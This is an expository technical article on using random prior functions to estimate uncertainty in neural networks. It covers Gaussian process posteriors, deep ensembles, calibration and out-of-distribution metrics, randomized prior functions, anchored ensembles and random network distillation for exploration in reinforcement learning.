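# Random prior functions for uncertainty estimation in deep networks, and their effect on calibration and out-of-distribution detection

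## Uncertainty, calibration and out-of-distribution inputs

A trained neural network returns an answer for every input of the right size, however little that input resembles its training data. A classifier trained on the ten handwritten digits will spread its probability over those digits even when it receives the letter Q or a photograph of a frog, and it will often put nearly all of the probability on one of them. Anyone relying on the classifier therefore also needs a measure of uncertainty that rises when the input is unfamiliar. Random prior functions are one way to get such a measure. A random prior function is a neural network whose weights are set at random and never trained. Researchers either add its output to that of a trainable network, repeating this with several different random functions, or train another network to copy it. They then measure uncertainty at a new input by how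 much the resulting networks' outputs differ, or by the copying error. Researchers disagree about whether this improves on simpler methods, and much of the disagreement depends on how they define and score uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data reduces only the epistemic kind. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) illustrates the difference with the Iris dataset, which contains petal measurements for three species. Two of the species overlap in petal length and width, so measuring more flowers would not settle which species a flower in the overlap belongs to. If a flower's petal measurements are unlike any in the dataset, its species is uncertain because of missing data, which measuring similar flowers could supply.

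### Prior and posterior

The standard Bayesian account of epistemic uncertainty starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might have produced the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under each function) and rescales the product to give the posterior. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, suggests a way to picture this: draw many random functions from the prior, discard those that miss the data points, and keep the rest. The remaining functions lie close together near the data. Far from the data, the prior determines how much they vary, and their spread there is the epistemic uncertainty.

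Nobody would compute a posterior that way, but for one class of priors an exact formula exists. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. To specify one, the user chooses a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. After $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance at a new input $x$ is

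$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(x),$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ those between $x$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount by which the observations have reduced it. With a single noise-free observation and the common squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}|x-x'|^2)$, the formula shrinks to $1 - \exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the observed point. The variance is zero at the point itself, 0.63 at distance one and 0.98 at distance two, by which time the prior has almost completely returned.

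With the kernel and noise level fixed, the posterior variance in this formula depends only on where the inputs lie, not on the observed labels. (Labels usually influence it indirectly, because practitioners tune the kernel to them.) It is therefore at least conceivable that a random network, which has nothing to do with the labels, could measure epistemic uncertainty.

The prior matters a good deal, though. Rasmussen and Williams generate data from a process with a length-scale of one, roughly the distance over which the function changes appreciably, and a noise level of 0.1. They then refit the same points with the wrong length-scale. With a length-scale of 0.3, the error bars widen sharply just beside the data. With a length-scale of 3, the fitted noise level rises to 0.89, and the model treats most of the signal as noise. So even the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends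 partly on the prior.

The computation needed for an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of training examples. For a robot-arm problem with 44,484 examples, Rasmussen and Williams therefore use an approximation built on a subset of 4,096. Neural networks scale much better, but their posterior has no exact formula. The usual prior for a network is a Gaussian distribution over its weights, and sampling from the resulting posterior is slow. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) ran five sampling chains for every setting they tried, each for 2,700 passes over the training data.

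### Deep ensembles

The most popular alternative drops the explicit posterior. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method that most later work uses as its baseline. Several networks with the same architecture, five by default, are trained independently, and their predicted probabilities are averaged. Each network starts from its own random weights and sees the whole training set in its own random order. The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers is one. Optionally, the networks also train on slightly perturbed copies of the examples, which helped on some datasets but not on others. Training each network on its own random resample of the data,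 the traditional way to make ensemble members differ, made results worse; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

For regression each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the ensemble of $M$ networks, whose average mean is $\mu_*$, is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \mu_*^2\Big).$$

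The first sum is the average noise estimate and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The bracket is the spread of the means and stands for epistemic uncertainty. Classification has an analogous split based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Suppose four networks all give two classes 50% each. Their average prediction is also 50/50, and their agreement suggests that the input is ambiguous. If instead two networks are certain of one class and two are certain of the other, the average is still 50/50, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero in the first case and at its maximum in the second.

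Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. They also trained networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them on NotMNIST, which contains letters in the same image format. The entropy of the ensemble's predictions on the letters rose as they added networks, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that takes less computation and averages many predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units.

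This method has no prior. The ensemble members differ because they started from different weights and saw the data in a different order, and no term in training keeps their predictions different on unfamiliar inputs. In an example using the Iris dataset, Ulmer and colleagues placed a test flower in an empty region about equally far from all three species. An ensemble of 50 networks still leaned towards two of them, though with more spread than elsewhere. That is one hand-picked point on a tiny dataset, and the NotMNIST result is more encouraging.

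### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should turn out correct. This is a separate matter from accuracy: a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated and of little use to anyone. For classifiers, confidence means the probability of the most likely class, and the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

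$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.65. It gets 51 of the first group right (85%) and 28 of the second (70%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Without the absolute value, the two errors would partly cancel.

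Many papers report the negative log-likelihood or the Brier score (the squared distance between predicted probabilities and the true label) instead of the ECE or alongside it. Both are proper scoring rules, so they improve with better calibration, but they also improve with accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues take better scores on MNIST as a sign of good calibration, but their ensemble also classified more digits correctly, which may explain some of the improvement.

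Their other test is closer to how people might use such a model. On a mixture of MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters, they discarded every prediction below a confidence threshold and plotted the accuracy of the rest against the threshold. Every prediction on a letter is wrong, so accuracy rises only if the letters receive low confidence. Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, and the ensembles did far better.

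A rising curve of this kind is evidence only about how well a model's confidence ranks its predictions. Suppose two models are both right on 90% of 50 easy inputs and 60% of 50 hard ones. Model A gives the two groups confidences of 0.90 and 0.60, while Model B gives them 0.99 and 0.97. Discarding the hard inputs raises accuracy from 75% to 90% for both models, so both curves rise by the same amount, but at different confidence thresholds. However, A has an ECE of zero and B has an ECE of 0.23. A reader could detect B's overconfidence by comparing the curve's height with the threshold, since at 0.95 B discards nothing and is right only 75% of the time, but could not detect it from the rise alone. The curve's height also depends on how many letters the experimenter mixes in.

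### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are inputs unlike the training data, and OOD detection means telling them from familiar ones, here using an uncertainty score. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three OOD images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three familiar ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the OOD image has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89. Like the accuracy-versus-confidence test, the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

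OOD detection results depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the experimenter picks. Far OOD inputs come from a different kind of dataset, while near OOD inputs are new classes of the same kind and are harder to detect. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) reports results for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the entropy of its predictions as the score. The AUROC was 0.908 against the house numbers of SVHN (far) and 0.872 against CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects (near). A network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST reached 0.995 against CIFAR-10. The line between near and far is not always clear. The same MNIST network scored 0.929 against SEMEION, another set of handwritten digits, which has no new classes and whose images a decent classifier might well label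 correctly.

The choice of score also affects out-of-distribution detection. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the MNIST images in training and testing, then measured how well the networks separated them from OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from other alphabets. The AUROC of plain entropy fell from 0.988 to 0.584, little better than chance, because the noise had made the digits ambiguous. Mutual information, computed from the disagreement between dropout predictions, fell only from 0.993 to 0.791, because it leaves out most of the aleatoric uncertainty that the noise had increased.

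Better calibration does not imply better OOD detection, or vice versa. When Fortuin and colleagues replaced the Gaussian prior on the weights of fully connected networks with heavier-tailed priors, calibration got worse on MNIST while OOD detection hardly changed. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, calibration improved but OOD detection got worse.

All of these measures assess marginal predictions, which are probability distributions over the label of a single input. A joint prediction is a probability distribution over the labels of several inputs, and it can contain information that the marginals lack. For repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias, for example, the joint prediction includes how the result of one toss changes the probabilities for the others. A Gaussian process gives joint predictions directly, because its posterior includes the covariances between function values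 at different inputs as well as the variance at each input.

### Three things called "prior networks"

The name "prior network" covers three methods in this literature, and only two of them involve random functions.

The exception is the Dirichlet Prior Network of Malinin and Gales, a classifier that outputs the parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. Each $\alpha_c$ divided by the total is the predicted probability of class $c$, and a larger total means the distribution is more concentrated around that prediction. The network is trained to output a sharp distribution on familiar inputs and a flat one on OOD examples. The researcher has to supply the OOD examples, which were synthetic images for MNIST and CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10. In 2018 Malinin and Gales reported an AUROC of 1.00 for MNIST against OMNIGLOT,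 where an ordinary network had 0.988, and 0.985 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the ordinary network had 0.908. Neither of their baselines was a deep ensemble, and neither was trained on OOD examples. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales found that their original loss spreads the distribution wrongly where classes overlap. Without an auxiliary loss, it raised the CIFAR-10 error to 14.7%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. A corrected loss reduced the error to 7.5%, while an ensemble of five networks had 6.6%. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) likewise reports that such models predict at the level of a single network, typically below an ensemble. The survey by Ulmer and colleagues cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that many losses in this family do not guarantee that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate. It also cites experiments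 by Kopetzki and colleagues in which detection deteriorated on OOD and deliberately perturbed inputs, so training on one kind of unusual input does not guarantee detection of another.

The two methods built on random functions need no OOD examples. In prior fitting, a predictor network learns to copy a fixed random network on the training inputs, and its error at a new input is used as the uncertainty estimate. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin et al., 2020) set out to justify this method theoretically. A randomized prior function is a fixed random network whose output is added to that of a trainable network, with a different random network for each member of an ensemble. Training can cancel the random part where there are data to fit, but the members should still differ elsewhere.

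## The case for adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member

Randomized prior functions come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns to choose actions that earn reward in an environment. An agent gathers its own training data, so it needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty to decide which unfamiliar situations to explore. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that popular measures can fail at this even in very simple problems. They objected that an ensemble's uncertainty comes only from the observed data.

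### Ensembles that have only seen zeros

Osband and colleagues started from the bootstrap, which trains each ensemble member on its own random resample of the data. The members disagree wherever the fit depends on which examples are in the resample. But if every label so far is zero, every resample contains only zero labels, and each member can fit its resample perfectly by predicting zero for all inputs, including those far from any data. An agent using this ensemble then predicts no reward anywhere and has no reason to explore.

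They illustrated this with eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, all labelled 0 except the rightmost, which is labelled 5. A plain ensemble of small networks, differing only in their random starting weights, fitted the points exactly and showed almost no spread, even well outside the range of the data. A bootstrapped ensemble spread out widely on the right, because some resamples include the 5 and others miss it, but it had almost no spread on the left, where all the labels are 0. This is one toy dataset, and networks don't have to extrapolate zeros as zeros, but the bootstrap has no mechanism to prevent them from doing so.

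Osband and Van Roy (2015) had earlier proposed a different remedy in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*. They mixed artificial examples into the observed data before resampling, so that some members would train on rewards nobody had observed, and described the resulting prior as "critical to effective exploration". However, someone has to invent the artificial inputs and labels, which is easier for a handful of possible actions than for images.

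Uncertainty has to shrink as data accumulate, and extra randomness alone does not ensure this. Monte Carlo dropout fails this requirement. Osband and colleagues proved that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged, because the dropout rate does not depend on the amount of data. An agent relying on dropout is therefore as uncertain after a thousand identical observations as after one.

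### The algorithm

The method of Osband and colleagues builds an ensemble of $K$ members. For each member $k$, the user carries out the following steps:

1. Initialise a trainable network $f_{\theta_k}$ with random weights in the usual way.
2. Make a noisy copy $\mathcal{D}_k$ of the training data, either by adding Gaussian noise to the labels or by bootstrapping.
3. Draw a random function $p_k$, typically a second network with random weights, and freeze it.
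4. Adjust $\theta_k$ by gradient descent to minimise the training loss of the sum $f_{\theta_k} + p_k$ on $\mathcal{D}_k$.

The member's prediction at input $x$ is then $f_{\theta_k}(x) + p_k(x)$. In practice, the user multiplies $p_k$ by a prior scale $\beta$, which sets how much the members' predictions differ before training.

Suppose a training input has the label 3, and two members' random functions output 1.5 and −0.5 for it. If we ignore label noise, training drives the two trainable networks towards 1.5 and 3.5, so both sums approach 3. At an unfamiliar input, the random functions might output 2 and −1 while the trainable networks output 1 and 1.2. The sums are then 3 and 0.2, so the members disagree.

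The fixed random function $p_k$ is added to the trainable network's output before the loss compares the sum with the label. A sufficiently flexible trainable network can therefore fit the labels by cancelling even a very large $p_k$ at the training inputs. A penalty for straying from $p_k$ would instead pull predictions away from the labels, and a larger penalty would pull harder. Adding $p_k$ only after training would spoil predictions on familiar inputs too, because the network would not have learned to cancel it.

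How much the members disagree away from the data depends on how their trainable networks generalise. If each network learned to output the label minus its random function $p_k$ everywhere, $p_k$ would cancel out of the prediction and the members would agree again.

### When the method gives the exact posterior

For linear models this worry disappears, because the procedure produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Osband and colleagues state this as Lemma 3. Let $f_\theta(x) = x^\top\theta$, with prior $\theta \sim N(\bar\theta, \lambda I)$ and Gaussian label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For each member, draw noisy labels $\tilde y_i \sim N(y_i, \sigma^2)$ and random weights $\tilde\theta \sim N(\bar\theta, \lambda I)$. One way to get a posterior sample is to fit the noisy labels with a penalty towards the random weights:

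$$\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta\|^2 .$$

The other is to keep the random weights as a fixed additive function and fit a correction to it:

$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - (f_{\tilde\theta} + f_\theta)(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The proof is short. The first problem is ordinary penalised least squares, with the solution

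$$A^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top \tilde y + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\tilde\theta\Big), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. This is a linear function of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian, and only its mean and covariance need checking. Replacing $\tilde y$ and $\tilde\theta$ by their means gives the posterior mean. For the covariance, the label noise contributes $\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X$ inside the bracket and the random weights contribute $\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I$. Together they make $A$, and $A^{-1}AA^{-1} = A^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance. The additive version follows by treating the total $\tilde\theta + \theta$ as the unknown, which turns the second problem into the first.

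A one-parameter example shows what the noisy labels and prior draws each do. The model is $y = \theta x$ with prior $N(0,1)$, noise variance 1 and a single observation, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. A member with noisy label $\tilde y$ and prior draw $\tilde\theta$ minimises $(\tilde y - \theta)^2 + (\tilde\theta - \theta)^2$, so it ends halfway between them, at $(\tilde y + \tilde\theta)/2$. If the label is 2.6 and the draw is 1.2, it ends at 1.9. In the additive version, the same member keeps 1.2 fixed and learns a correction of 0.7, which again gives 1.9. Over many members the mean is $(2+0)/2 = 1$ and the variance is $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$, matching the exact posterior from Bayes' rule.

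Suppose we add a second weight, also with prior $N(0,1)$, for a feature that was zero in the one observation. The data carry no information about this weight, so its posterior variance should still be 1.

| What varies between members | Variance of the first weight | Variance of the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels and prior draws (exact posterior) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prior draws only | 0.25 | 1 |
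| Noisy labels only | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Using only noisy labels gives no uncertainty about the second weight, which the data did not inform. This is a simple example of the objection to the bootstrap. Using only prior draws instead gives exactly the right uncertainty for the second weight and understates it only for the weight that the data did inform.

The zeros in the last row arise because all members minimise the same loss, a squared error plus a penalty on the weights. This loss is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, which every member reaches wherever it starts. The ensemble therefore has no spread, however many members it has. Ordinary deep ensembles can have spread because their losses are not convex, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. If the penalty on the weights were removed, gradient descent would leave the second weight at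 its random starting value, and the starting weights would act somewhat like draws from a prior. This possibility is central to the analysis of very wide networks.

The lemma assumes a linear model, Gaussian noise and the correct values of $\sigma^2$ and $\lambda$. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) also states that the spread of such an ensemble mimics the posterior in general and matches it exactly only in the linear-Gaussian case. The additive form in the lemma includes a penalty that keeps the correction small, whereas the algorithm as written has only the training loss. In the one-weight example, dropping this penalty would let each correction cancel its prior draw. Every member would end at its noisy label, so the ensemble would have mean 2 and variance 1, and the prior would have no effect. Osband and colleagues present the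 lemma as a "sanity check" and base their case for deep networks on experiments.

### The same construction in geostatistics and astrophysics

The idea of drawing a random function and then correcting it to fit the data is older than deep learning. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes*, trace it to geostatistics in the early 1970s. The formula carries the name of Georges Matheron, a pioneer of that field, who thought it too obvious to publish. For a Gaussian process with noise-free observations $y$ at inputs $X$, it turns a prior draw $p$ into a posterior draw:

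$$p(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(y - p(X)\big).$$

The second term measures how far the random function misses the data and spreads the correction to nearby inputs through the kernel.

Astrophysicists rediscovered closely related ideas in the 1990s. Hoffman and Ribak (1991), in *Constrained Realizations of Gaussian Fields*, wanted random starting conditions for simulations of the universe that contained features astronomers had observed. They first generate an unconstrained random field and calculate the average field given its values at the points of interest. They subtract this average from the random field, then add the average field given the desired values to the residual. The method works because the statistics of the residual do not depend on the desired values. To test it, they generated 100 fields on a 32 × 32 × 32 grid, each with a peak three standard deviations high at the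 centre, and the mean and spread of the fields agreed with theory.

*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses a method related to the penalised form of Lemma 3. The method samples the posterior of a linear model by fitting random noise with a penalty towards a prior draw, then adding the result to the posterior mean. Rewriting the solution in terms of the observations instead of the weights gives Matheron's rule. The paper applies the method to image classifiers as large as ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, but only after replacing the trained network with a linear approximation. This restores the linearity that exact sampling requires, but the linear model only approximates the trained network.

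In a randomized prior function, the trainable network has to learn the correction that the kernel supplies in Matheron's rule. With the squared exponential kernel and one observation, the correction falls to 61% of its full size at distance one and 14% at distance two, so the random function survives almost intact far from the data. A trained network's correction isn't guaranteed to shrink this way. The network often has much the same architecture as the random function, so it might learn to cancel that function everywhere. This seems to happen at least sometimes. On a synthetic regression task in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), the uncertainty collapsed between clusters of training points both for an ensemble and for a model whose prior was an ordinary random network. Another choice of random function preserved the uncertainty.

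### Random functions or random weights

The two forms in Lemma 3 are equivalent for linear models but lead to different algorithms for deep networks. The first pulls the network's weights towards a random draw, while the second adds a random function to its output. Osband and colleagues prefer the additive form for two reasons. First, a network usually has far more weights than outputs, and beliefs about the outputs matter most, so it makes sense to impose the prior there. Second, gradient descent also needs initial weights, and a good starting point need not be a good prior. The additive form lets the user choose the two separately.

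Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, developed the penalised form under the name of anchored ensembles. Each member $j$ of an ensemble has its own random anchor $\theta_{\mathrm{anc},j}$, drawn from the prior over weights, and for regression it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\|y - \hat y_j\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\big\|\Gamma^{1/2}(\theta_j - \theta_{\mathrm{anc},j})\big\|^2,$$

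where $N$ is the number of training examples and the diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ contains the noise variance divided by the prior variance of each weight. Setting every anchor to zero gives the standard penalty on large weights, which pushes all members towards the same solution.

Pearce and colleagues add no noise to the labels, so their method corresponds to the "prior draws only" row of the table above. They prove that, when the prior and the likelihood are Gaussian in the weights, the ensemble has the correct mean but generally too little variance. Its covariance is $\Sigma_{\text{post}}\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{post}}$ instead of the exact $\Sigma_{\text{post}}$. In the one-observation example, the ensemble's variance is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.5. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution would fix this, and in the example raising the anchor variance from 1 to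 2 restores the correct variance. But choosing the right width requires knowing how tightly the data constrain every weight, which is infeasible for most models.

The narrower anchors do no harm in two special cases. The first is a weight that has no effect on predictions for the training data but could affect predictions for new data. In a digit classifier, the weights attached to corner pixels are like this if those pixels are blank in every training image. The second is a group of perfectly correlated weights, where the data fix some combination exactly and leave the rest free. Pearce and colleagues argue that both cases partly occur in real networks, and that this is why their ensembles resembled exact Bayesian answers on small problems. On the Boston housing dataset, the gap between an anchored ensemble and a matching Gaussian process shrank as they used wider networks and more of them,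 although a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

Pearce and colleagues compared anchored ensembles with the published results for deep ensembles on ten standard regression datasets, using negative log-likelihood (lower is better), and the results were mixed. Anchored ensembles were clearly better on the three datasets with the least label noise, scoring 0.96 against 1.38 on Energy, −7.17 against −5.63 on Naval and 0.37 against 1.18 on Yacht. Deep ensembles had the better average on six of the other seven, sometimes by a margin within the error bars. The deep ensembles also estimated the noise separately for each input, which helps when noise is high. A single network with one constant error bar beat both methods on Energy, and Pearce and colleagues question whether the benchmark tests uncertainty properly.

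They also tested classifiers on unfamiliar inputs by counting how often each ensemble assigned at least 90% probability to one class. The results below are for three kinds of five-member ensemble trained on FashionMNIST.

| Inputs | No penalty | Penalty towards zero | Penalty towards random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 73.3% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| "Edge" images | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
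| CIFAR photographs | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Distorted images | 36.4% | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| Random noise | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because those ensembles were equally confident on the training data and almost equally accurate (87.8% and 88.0%). The anchors reduced misplaced confidence on photographs, digits, distorted images and noise, but not on the "edge" images, the category nearest to the training data. In the corresponding CIFAR-10 experiment, this category consisted of classes held out of training. Compared with the ensemble with no penalty, part of the reduction comes from lower confidence on everything, including the training data. Results at a single confidence threshold do not give an AUROC, and the table concerns random weights, so it is only indirect evidence about random functions. Even so,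 the anchors helped on far OOD inputs but not on near ones, as one might expect from a prior that matters only where the data have little influence.

### Exploration experiments

Osband and colleagues tested the additive form in reinforcement learning with deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward (the Q-value) of each action in each state. At the start of each episode, their agent picks one ensemble member at random, and it takes the actions with that member's highest Q-values until the episode ends. This approximates Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. The bootstrap consists of adding each new experience to each member's training data with a probability of 50%.

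A Q-network trains on the difference between its estimate for the current state $s$ and action $a$ and a target built from the reward $r$ and its estimate for the next state $s'$. With a random prior the squared error becomes

$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'}\,(f_{\theta^-} + p)(s',a') - (f_\theta + p)(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts future rewards and $\theta^-$ is an earlier copy of the weights. The random function appears on both sides. If one member's $p$ happens to be high at a state that the agent has never visited, training passes that high value back to the states leading there. When the agent next follows this member, it may head for the unvisited state over many steps and accept small losses on the way. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration. A random function almost never encodes a good plan, and it does not need to. It is enough that, for each new state, some member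 overestimates the value sufficiently to make the trip seem worthwhile.

Their first test was a chain problem on a grid of $N$ by $N$ cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, choosing between two actions that move it left or right. The action that moves it right varies randomly from cell to cell. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/$N$, and the only reward, 1, is at the far right. The best possible return is 0.99, which requires moving right at every step, and every other plan earns zero or less. An agent that explores by acting at random needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn the best plan.

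The researchers compared three 20-member ensembles on problems of size $N$ from 5 to 60: a plain bootstrap, a bootstrap with a penalty towards the random starting weights, and a bootstrap with additive random functions. All three did much better than an agent that takes an occasional random action, but only the additive version worked on the large problems. Its learning time grew roughly as the cube of $N$, so going from size 30 to size 60 multiplies the time by eight, whereas growth proportional to $2^N$ would multiply it by about a billion. Dropout and networks with learned weight noise failed on the larger problems even after tuning. An agent that received a bonus for visiting rarely seen states also did much worse, even with exact visit counts.

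Theory supports this result in the linear case. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) proves that a linear version, using noisy data and a random prior draw, loses only a polynomial amount of reward while it learns in problems with finitely many states. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) calls the prior draw essential to this kind of algorithm, because without it the first value estimates would not be random. However, the linear theory cannot explain why additive functions beat the penalty on weights, since Lemma 3 shows that the two are equivalent in the linear case. Osband and colleagues suggest that in large networks a penalty on the weights does little to constrain the outputs. They also anchored each network at its own starting weights, which may have contributed to the gap. Pearce and colleagues got better results when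 they drew the anchors and the starting weights separately, so the chain experiment may understate how well anchoring can work.

In the second test, the agent must move a cart to swing up a pole that starts out hanging down. It receives a reward only while the pole is upright and nearly still and the cart is centred, and each movement of the cart carries a penalty of 0.1. The states are continuous, so the agent cannot learn them one at a time as it could in the grid. Only the ensemble with random priors learned the task. A standard Q-network, the bootstrap without priors and D4PG, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, never achieved a positive reward.

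The last test was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards. The agent saw only the pixels, and the ensemble members shared the image-processing layers to save computation. The researchers averaged over only three runs per setting. They found that adding the prior network qualitatively changed the agent's behaviour and could be critical to successful exploration.

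The prior scale $\beta$ had a large effect throughout. On the chain problem, the researchers chose $\beta = 10$ by grid search, so the random functions had ten times the output of a freshly initialised network of the same kind. On the cart-and-pole task, agents with a small $\beta$ soon learned to stand still and earned nothing. Agents with a large $\beta$ took longer to unlearn the random values, although Osband and colleagues expected them to succeed eventually. Larger ensembles also helped, but the gain levelled off fairly early.

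These experiments measure exploration, not calibration or OOD detection, and success at exploration does not imply success at either. An agent can explore well even if its uncertainty estimates are far too large, as long as they are high where the agent should explore and shrink after it visits. A grid search that selects $\beta$ for fast learning will therefore not necessarily find the value that would make those estimates accurate.

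## The case for using the error in copying a random network

Osband and colleagues used an ensemble, each member with its own random function, to make their agent explore. In the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used only one random function. They trained a network to copy it and rewarded the agent for reaching places where the copy was poor. Ciosek and colleagues later turned this into prior fitting, a general method for estimating uncertainty, and developed a theory for it.

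### Random network distillation

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. If there are finitely many states, the agent can count its visits $n$ to each and receive a bonus such as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Counting is of little use in a video game, where most screens appear at most once. A common substitute is to train a network to predict something about the states and use its prediction error as the bonus, since networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data.

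If the network predicts the next screen, the agent may get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static, because the prediction errors there never shrink. Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state kept going back and forth between two rooms.

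Their solution was to predict the output of a fixed random network, which is always the same for the same input. The random network, or target, turns an observation $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $k$ numbers. A second network, the predictor $\hat f$, trains on the observations collected so far to minimise

$$\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2 .$$

The bonus for a new observation is this same squared error.

Burda and colleagues list four possible causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a target that the predictor cannot represent, and a failure of training to find the best predictor. Only the first is epistemic uncertainty. A fixed target network removes the second cause and a predictor with enough capacity removes the third, but training can still fail to find the best predictor.

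In a small test on MNIST, they trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, changing the proportions but not the total number of images. The copying error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the error behaved somewhat like a visit count. But the test did not measure how well the error separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

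The method worked well for exploration. The table gives average final scores on three games with rare rewards. All three agents used the same learning algorithm, and the agents in the last two columns differ only in what the bonus network was trained to predict.

| Game | No bonus | Copying-error bonus | Next-state bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 |
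| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 |

The average human score on Montezuma's Revenge is 4,753. On three other games the bonus made little difference, and on one of them, Pitfall, no agent found any positive reward. A bonus based on the errors of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, also improved on having no bonus, but by less than the random-network bonus did. Some of the benefit therefore comes from prediction errors in general and not from the random target.

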